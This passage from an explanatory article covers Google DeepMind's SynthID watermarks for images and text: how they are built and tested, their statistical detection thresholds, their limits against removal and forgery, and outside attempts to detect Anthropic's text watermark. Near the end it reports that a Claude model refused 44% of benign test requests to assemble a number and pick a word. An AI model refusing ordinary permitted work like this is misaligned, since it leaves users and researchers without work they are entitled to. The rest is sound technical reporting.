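But the limit on the change is much harder to define. The team's verification papers capped the change to each pixel, whereas d is supposed to represent human perception, for which nobody has an exact formula. Toxic text posed a similar difficulty, and the researchers again relied on people. In internal tests, they looked at an original and its marked copy side by side and tried to pick the marked one. The goal was a success rate within ten percentage points of chance. Outside raters saw only one version of a picture and looked for flaws. Gowal and colleagues considered the mark invisible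 if the raters reported flaws about equally often in marked and unmarked pictures.

### Random edits and deliberate attacks

Random edits are a poor model of a deliberate attempt to remove the watermark. If the decoder finds the mark after 999 of 1,000 possible edits, its average is excellent, but an attacker can still use the one edit that defeats it. Security therefore requires replacing the average over τ with a maximum, the same change that turns ordinary training into adversarial training. An attacker can also forge a watermark by making the decoder find one in a picture that Google's models did not make, perhaps to discredit a real photograph.

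Gowal and colleagues call this worst-case problem "largely unsolved". They sought robustness only against attackers with limited information and computing power, such as those who can submit pictures to a detector but can't inspect its network. Their stated goal was to make such attacks too expensive on a large scale. This is much more modest than the team's earlier attempts at formal proof, but understandable, since someone removing a watermark may be willing to damage the picture visibly.

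Several defences work outside the decoder. The encoder makes each mark depend on the picture's content, so a mark copied from one picture is less likely to work on another. Operators can limit how often anyone can query the detector. They can also update the decoder when they learn of a new attack, but they cannot recall pictures that already carry an old mark, so weaknesses in the encoder last longer.

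Another defence comes directly from the team's research. In 2021 Gowal, Huang, Kohli and two others published a method for learning embeddings that resist adversarial changes. An embedding is a short list of numbers that summarises a picture, so that similar pictures get similar lists. Google can store the embeddings of generated pictures and later search them for a match. Gowal and colleagues cite the 2021 paper for this purpose and suggest accepting a picture as genuine output only if it has both the right watermark and a matching embedding. A forger would then have to defeat two checks that tend to fail in different ways. The same combination appears in the patent's title.

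Gowal also returned to proofs, this time in cryptography. A public watermark detector is hard to secure because attackers can use it to test their attacks. Gowal studied this problem with Fairoze, Ortiz-Jimenez and other colleagues in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025). They built a watermark that anyone can detect and provably nobody can forge, but it has limited robustness to editing. They then proved that a scheme combining digital signatures, a watermark and robust embeddings could be publicly detectable, unforgeable and robust. SynthID-Image does not have this guarantee, and its developers list public detection using signatures as future work.

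In March 2026, an independent developer claimed to be able to remove and forge SynthID's image watermark. As of September 2026, PPC Land had found no independent replication and no published response from Google.

### Testing SynthID-O

The published evaluation covers SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners. SynthID-O hides 136 bits in a 512 × 512 pixel image. Gowal and colleagues compared it with StegaStamp, two versions of Adobe's TrustMark, Microsoft's InvisMark, Meta's WAM, and two versions of Meta's VideoSeal.

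They applied 30 kinds of edit to 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, first at random strengths and then at the greatest strength in each range. They set every detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures, averaged over the full-strength edits. The table shows how many marked pictures each system found. It gives the higher figure where tied scores produced a range.

| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM | VideoSeal-1.0 | StegaStamp |
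|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% | 88.87% | 72.57% |
| All, full strength | 99.72% | 83.37% | 76.89% | 66.79% |
| Noise, full strength | 99.96% | 100.00% | 97.89% | 100.00% |
| Cropping, rotation and similar, full strength | 99.97% | 76.04% | 51.86% | 15.87% |
| Combined edits, full strength | 98.06% | 55.96% | 31.38% | 27.83% |

The other systems performed well on some edits but often lost the mark when someone changed the picture's geometry or combined several edits. InvisMark and TrustMark detected fewer than 70% of marked pictures across all full-strength edits. Outside the laboratory, Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's checker missed cropped fakes made with Meta's own tools, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*.

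SynthID-O's message survived edits less reliably than the watermark itself. Across all full-strength edits, the decoder recovered 98.07% of the bits, leaving an average of two to three wrong bits in a 136-bit message. For combined edits, the share fell to 89.46%. A customer who needs the exact message therefore has to use some of the bits for error correction.

Raters assessed picture quality on 1,000 images from Imagen, giving 10,000 judgements per system. SynthID-O caused the smallest increase in reported flaws. StegaStamp had good results against noise but caused the largest increase in flaws. VideoSeal-0.0 and TrustMark-Q scored well on automatic measures of quality but poorly with the raters.

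The comparison probably favours SynthID-O somewhat, because its developers chose the edits while building it and trained the encoder and decoder on a wide range of such edits. "Full strength" means the most severe setting of a known edit, not an edit found by searching for whatever defeats the detector. The results are good evidence of robustness to everyday use, but little evidence of robustness to attacks. Outsiders can't easily repeat the tests because Google hasn't released the model. In December 2025, Souček, Fernandez and colleagues at Meta reported a new state of the art in image and video watermarking. One of them, Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi, had been a core contributor to SynthID-Image.

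A false positive rate of 0.1% sounds low, but a million checks of unmarked pictures would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Gowal and colleagues therefore proposed a way to control errors without assuming that the decoder's scores follow a particular statistical pattern. They compare a new picture's score with the scores of a reserve of pictures known to be unmarked. If m of n reserve pictures score at least as high, the chance of such a result for an unmarked picture is estimated as

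p = (1 + m) / (n + 1)

With 9,999 reserve pictures, a limit of 0.1% means that the detector may report a watermark only if at most nine of them score as high as the picture being tested. A second reserve, made up of marked pictures, is used to limit how often the detector misses a watermark. The detector can leave a picture unclassified if it doesn't clearly fit either group. The guarantee is statistical, unlike those of formal verification, and applies only to pictures that resemble the reserve pictures.

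### From a trial to a public detector

Google extended SynthID to text and video in May 2024 (Google DeepMind, *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*, 2024). The text system uses a different method, which Dathathri helped develop. By May 2025 Google had watermarked more than 10 billion items, and it opened an early version of its detector to journalists, media professionals and researchers. It added SynthID checks for images to its Gemini app in November 2025 and for videos a month later.

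By 19 May 2026, SynthID had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, and people had used the SynthID checks in Gemini 50 million times. Google named OpenAI, the Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs as adopters. The chipmaker Nvidia also uses the watermark on the output of its Cosmos models. OpenAI applies it together with C2PA to images from ChatGPT and its other products.

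European law gives companies a reason to adopt such systems. According to PPC Land, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark synthetic content in machine-readable form since 2 August 2026. An accompanying code of practice, which Google signed in July, requires at least two kinds of marking for images, video and audio. C2PA, which records more detail, and SynthID, which is harder to lose, can together meet this requirement. In August, Anthropic introduced its own text watermark alongside C2PA instead of using Google's system.

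On 7 October 2026, Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a public detector, a website that checks images, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon". According to Constantin, Google had by then reported more than 180 billion marked images and videos and 240,000 years of marked audio. Its checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome were handling over a million requests a day. These figures do not measure the detector's accuracy.

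A negative result proves little, because the picture may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID or may have lost its watermark. A positive result doesn't show whether AI made the whole picture or somebody used AI to edit a photograph.

The public detector also gives any attacker the limited access that Gowal and colleagues designed their defences against. Google requires users to sign in and bars bulk queries. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google deletes uploads after returning a result but keeps a signature of each file for 24 hours. The query limits matter because attackers who cannot inspect the decoder may need many attempts to learn how it responds.

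### The group today

Two of the seven team members listed in 2019, Gowal and Kohli, co-wrote the 2025 SynthID-Image paper. Gowal is its lead, and both are corresponding authors. Rudy Bunel, who was a collaborator of the team in 2019, and Jamie Hayes, the first author of the 2020 paper, are core contributors. Patent Leaderboard's *Rudy Bunel* lists Bunel as a co-inventor on the provenance patent. The SynthID group therefore includes a small part of the old team, its former collaborators and many newer colleagues.

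Kohli's unit now has a broader name. *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) gives his title as vice president for "Science and Strategic Initiatives". Google's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Provenance, DeepMind*, posted on 7 August 2026, places the watermarking researchers in Strategic Initiatives. It describes their purpose as enabling "trustworthy, robust and reliable machine learning" and gives SynthID as a public example of their recent work. It lists robustness, the provenance of synthetic media and the trustworthiness of data as possible research subjects.

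This wording is close to the names that Kohli's biographies give the old team, such as "Robust and Reliable AI". Despite the description, the job does not require a background in robustness. Applicants need a published paper on robustness or on generating or classifying images or video, so a specialist in video generation would qualify. Experience with adversarial robustness is one of several preferred qualifications, and the advertisement does not mention formal verification.

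## Sumanth Dathathri and the watermarking of text

Text is harder to watermark than a picture. SynthID-Image can change every pixel by an amount that nobody notices, but changing a letter makes a spelling mistake and changing a word can alter the meaning. SynthID-Text, whose development Dathathri and Kohli led, therefore works while a language model is writing, by influencing its choices between words that would fit about equally well.

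Dathathri was first author of the paper describing the method, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in *Nature* in October 2024. Google had already been using the method in its Gemini app for several months.

### Choosing words with a secret key

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then uses a random number to choose one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…". The next word is unlikely to be "sugary" but could be "overcast" or "grey", and readers rarely care which of those two it is.

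A watermark replaces the random number with one that only looks random. This number comes from applying a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable but repeatable number, to a secret key and the last few tokens. Anyone with the key can later repeat the calculation and check whether the words fit it. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as random for the players, but someone who knows pi could tell from a record of the moves that its digits were used.

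Others had used this idea before. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) proposed using the key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step and making the green ones more likely. In one example, a passage expected to contain 9 green tokens by chance contained 28, which had a probability of about 6 in 100 trillion. This method, however, distorts the model's word choices. In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had proposed a method that preserves the model's probabilities on average. But with his method, the same prompt and key always produce the same answer, as Sander, Chang and colleagues explain in *TextSeal* (2026). SynthID-Text also preserves the probabilities on average, but it allows varied answers.

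### The tournament

SynthID-Text compares candidate tokens in pairs. It uses the key and the recent tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, each equally likely. In a tournament with one round, the system uses the model's probabilities to draw two candidates, which may be the same token. It keeps the one with the higher score and breaks ties at random.

Let p(x) be the model's probability for token x, g(x) its score, and G the average score under p. The probability that x wins a match against y is p(x) p(y) (1 + g(x) − g(y)). The bracket equals 2 if x has the higher score, because x wins whether it comes first or second. It equals 1 for a tie and 0 if x has the lower score. Adding this up over all possible opponents gives the new probability, a formula that also appears in Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary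 LLM Watermarks*:

p′(x) = p(x) × (1 + g(x) − G)

Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.5, "overcast" 0.3 and "wet" 0.2, and that their scores are 1, 0 and 1. Then G is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The formula multiplies the probabilities of "grey" and "wet" by 1.3, which gives 0.65 and 0.26, and that of "overcast" by 0.3, which gives 0.09. The expected score of the chosen word rises from 0.7 to 0.91, since "overcast" is chosen only if both candidates are "overcast", which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

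The scores will be different after different words, so the watermark does not consistently disfavor "overcast". It is called "non-distortionary" because a word's probability, averaged over all possible scores, equals the model's own probability. This holds because g(x) and G both average 1/2, which makes the average multiplier 1. For example, "grey" has an average probability of 0.625 when its score is 1 and 0.375 when its score is 0, and the mean of the two is the original 0.5.

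The guarantee applies to a single token. If the same few words recur in a text, their scores recur too and favour the same continuation. SynthID-Text therefore watermarks only the first continuation of each context and samples normally after that. It also has a distortionary mode, which, according to Nature Asia, gives up a little quality for a stronger watermark.

The full tournament has several rounds, each with new scores. A tournament of m rounds starts with 2ᵐ candidates, and the winners of each round meet in pairs until one is left. Thirty rounds would need more than a billion candidates, but software can get the same result by applying the formula 30 times. If the second-round scores in the example are 0 for "grey" and 1 for the other two words, G is now 0.09 + 0.26 = 0.35, and the probabilities become about 0.42, 0.15 and 0.43. "Wet" scored 1 both times, and its probability has more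 than doubled over the two rounds.

### Detection

The detector needs the text and the key but not the language model. It recomputes the score of every token in every round and takes the average. The average is about 0.5 for ordinary text, as it would be for a series of coin flips, and higher for watermarked text.

How much more depends on how uncertain the model was. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google’s SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, give the expected score of a chosen token in one round, averaged over all possible scores:

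(3 − C) / 4, where C = Σ p(x)²

C is the probability that two independent draws produce the same token. With the weather example, C is 0.38 and the expected score is 0.655. If the model gives one token a 99% probability and a single alternative the other 1%, C is about 0.98 and the expected score is 0.505. Such a token carries almost no signal because the two candidates are nearly always the same. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next.

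Every round also uses up some of the uncertainty. After the first round of the weather example, C has risen to 0.50 and the expected score in the second round falls to 0.625. The *Nature* paper therefore offered a weighted average that counts later rounds less, as *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that this decline occurs in all existing watermarks that stack distortion-free layers. Omidi and colleagues showed that with a plain average, adding rounds eventually makes detection worse because the last rounds contribute noise and no signal.

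To control false alarms, the detector reports a watermark only if the average exceeds a threshold. For T tokens and m rounds it is

τ = 1/2 + z / (2√(mT))

where z depends on the false positive rate and is 2.33 for a rate of 1%. A text of 400 tokens with 30 rounds has to average more than 0.511. A text of 50 tokens has to average more than 0.530, so its scores must exceed chance by nearly three times as much. This is why short texts are hard to detect.

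A stronger, "Bayesian" detector learns from examples how scores are distributed in marked and unmarked text. It must be trained separately for each key, according to Google DeepMind's published code, *SynthID Text*. Hugging Face, a widely used platform for AI models, recommends at least 10,000 training examples in *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), which announced the open-source release there.

### Tests on open models and in Gemini

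Dathathri and colleagues tested detection on openly available models from Google's Gemma family and the French company Mistral. Omidi and colleagues describe the main result for a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters, which answered questions from ELI5, a dataset drawn from an internet forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers compared 1,500 watermarked texts with 10,000 unwatermarked ones, each 400 tokens long, using 30 rounds and the Bayesian detector. At a false positive rate of 1%, SynthID-Text found 85% of the watermarked texts, while the best earlier method found 73%.

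This was a clear improvement, but the detector still missed about one text in seven. The false positive rate was also ten times the 0.1% used in the SynthID-O tests, and the detector would miss more watermarked text at a stricter threshold.

The main evidence on quality is a live experiment with about 20 million Gemini responses. Google used a watermarked model for part of Gemini's traffic and compared how often people gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. According to Anthropic's summary, the watermarked and unwatermarked models showed no statistically significant difference. In a separate study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side and also saw no difference in quality. The live test would probably have revealed a general decline, but it is less suited to detecting a loss of variety because a user who sees one answer can't tell how much others would have differed.

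SynthID-Text adds little delay. Nature Asia calls its effect on computing requirements negligible, and Sander and colleagues at Meta later measured the delay at about 0.24 milliseconds per token, with ten tournament rounds on one graphics processor. This was 1.1% of the time per token for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 0.4% for one with 27 billion. The percentage is lower for the larger model because it takes longer to compute each token, while the tournament takes about the same time for both.

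### Rewriting, translation and other limits

Google DeepMind acknowledged in its 2024 announcement that SynthID-Text is not a complete solution. The watermark survives cropping, small wording changes and mild paraphrasing. Thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence, because detection depends on both the chosen tokens and the ones before them. Hugging Face suggests examining tokens in windows of five and warns that a longer window makes the watermark easier to detect but also easier to break, since each changed word affects more scores.

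Factual answers, recited poems and computer code give the model little choice, so they carry little watermark signal. Proofread text also carries little, because nearly all the words come from somebody else. A translation, however, carries a full watermark even if a person wrote the original, because the model chooses every word.

As with pictures, a negative result proves little, because a detector recognises only the watermark that belongs to its own key.

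Robustness to editing also has a disadvantage. If somebody inserts the word "not" into a long watermarked answer, the average score hardly changes, and the detector still attributes the altered text to the model. Feng and colleagues propose using the same tournament formula with two keys. Some rounds depend on a short stretch of preceding text and survive edits, while others depend on everything written so far and fail after any change. A text that passes the first kind of test but fails the second has probably been altered. In experiments with two small models, the method's detection rate for tampering was more than 66 percentage points higher than that of the best single-signal watermark.

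### Comparison with a rival from Meta

*TextSeal* describes Meta's watermark, which builds on Aaronson's method and alternates between two keys to restore variety in the answers. Sander and colleagues found that at the same level of variety, it was easier to detect than SynthID-Text. They also cite a large comparison from 2025 in which Aaronson's original method offered by far the best balance of detectability and quality. SynthID-Text's lead over earlier methods therefore seems to depend on how researchers measure it, especially how much they value varied answers.

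Meta's comparison doesn't show how SynthID-Text performs at its best, because it used the average-score test instead of the stronger Bayesian detector, and at most 20 rounds instead of 30. Sander and colleagues said they chose this test chiefly because the Bayesian detector has no controlled false positive rate and depends on the kind of text in its training data.

They also studied documents in which only one part is watermarked. When they hid 400 watermarked tokens in ordinary Wikipedia text, tests of the whole document no longer detected the watermark once the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens. Testing many smaller passages separately, with a correction for the number of tests, still detected it in a document of 12,000 tokens.

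### Statistical assurance

SynthID-Text has a proof of the general kind that the team's verification work sought, but it is about the quality of the text. It shows that a non-distortionary tournament preserves whatever probabilities the model produces, on average over the random scores. There is no such proof that the detector is always right, and it plainly gets some texts wrong.

The average-score test lets an operator choose the rate of false alarms. If the hash function behaves like a series of independent coin flips, unwatermarked texts will exceed the threshold at about that rate. This guarantee means little for a particular person's text, because a given text and key always produce the same score. A writer whose essay triggers a false alarm would trigger it again at every check. The Bayesian detector has no such guarantee, but an operator can estimate its error rate using texts known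 to be unwatermarked.

Dathathri's next paper on watermarking, *Watermarking Needs Input Repetition Masking* (Khachaturov, Mullins and colleagues, April 2025), examined a case in which the assumption of independence fails. It tested whether an unwatermarked model picks up a watermark from the text it is replying to. Khachaturov ran all the experiments, while Dathathri and Ilia Shumailov, the other authors, had purely advisory roles.

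A watermarked model wrote to an unwatermarked one, and a detector with a false positive rate of 1% checked the replies. The researchers tested Aaronson's method and the green-and-red method on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. When both models had 7 billion parameters and the unwatermarked model's replies were checked in joined groups of five, the detector flagged 6.6% with Aaronson's method and 13.0% with the green-and-red method. The highest rate in any pairing of these models was 18.2%. The rates exceeded 1% because the unwatermarked model reused watermarked phrases from the other model.

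The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, with rates between 0.9% and 2.5%. The results also varied widely among the three keys tested. Khachaturov and colleagues did not test SynthID-Text, but they expected other watermarks to have the same problem to some extent, since a model that quotes watermarked text will reproduce the mark.

They also analyzed hundreds of long conversations between people and chatbots, using a general detector of AI-like writing, not a watermark detector. As the conversations went on, people wrote more text that the detector classified as machine-like. This supports the claim that people adapt their style to a chatbot, but it does not show that they reproduce a watermark.

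Khachaturov and colleagues recommended lower false positive rates and longer contexts, although longer contexts make the watermark less robust. They also proposed extending SynthID-Text's rule about repeated contexts to the prompt, so that the system would leave a continuation unmarked if its context had already appeared in the user's text. When they masked repeated input this way, the copied watermark disappeared.

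### Anthropic's version and outside checks

The text watermark that Anthropic introduced in August 2026 uses a version of Google's SynthID-Text with its own keys. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* currently lists 19 models. On six older ones, the watermark may fail if a user changes settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words.

Checking for such a watermark without the key is difficult. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes a statistical test that reliably detected SynthID-Text in a Gemma model the researchers had watermarked themselves. The test found no sign of the watermark in Gemini 1.5 Flash when they used it through the developer API, which is consistent with DeepMind's statement that it had deployed the watermark on Gemini's website and app.

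Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried this approach on Claude in September 2026. In the test, a model copies a sentence containing a string of digits and then chooses one of four words, such as the names of fruits. If the digits are part of the context for the watermark, changing them should shift the model's preferences consistently. Ten versions of the test found no sign of a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic had said it was watermarked.

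Experiments on an open model revealed a possible reason. If the watermark treats contexts in the prompt as already used, it switches off exactly where the model copies the digits, so the test can't detect it. Khachaturov and colleagues had proposed this change, but Desyatirikov did not establish whether Claude uses it.

A redesigned test required the model to assemble a 40-digit number itself. Fable's word preferences varied with the last digit over a range of 0.57, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models thought to be unwatermarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than others, which violated the conditions Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open model without a watermark also showed a range of 0.59. Under the plan, the verdict was therefore "inconclusive". By November Anthropic had watermarked the other two Claude models, and one of them then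 showed a shift as large as Fable's, with no refusals. This makes a watermark the most likely explanation but does not confirm it.

Official detectors for text are less accessible than those for pictures. Anthropic's is in private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organisations. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, does not mention text among the media that Google's public detector can check. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) reports that Gemini gave only a yes-or-no result without a confidence score, so the study had to use the open-source version to measure how well the watermark survived changes.

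### The authors and Dathathri's later work

Kohli, Gowal, Stanforth and Huang, four of the seven people listed as members of the team in 2019, are among the *Nature* paper's 24 authors. In its announcement, Google DeepMind names Dathathri and Kohli as the project's leaders, thanks Huang and Johannes Welbl for helping to start it, and credits Gowal and Stanforth with technical input and feedback. Hugging Face later thanked Stanforth for also contributing to the open-source release.

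Dathathri, Huang and Welbl contributed equally to the 2021 paper on toxic text, which makes that work on language models a more direct predecessor of SynthID-Text than the verification papers. Like SynthID-Text, PPLM, one of the methods tested in the 2021 paper, acted while the model generated text. The overlap in authors doesn't show when the watermarking project began.

The latest dated evidence of where Dathathri works is the April 2025 paper, which lists Dathathri at Google DeepMind. Dathathri's website is undated and lists no paper newer than 2020, so it can't show whether Dathathri is still there.
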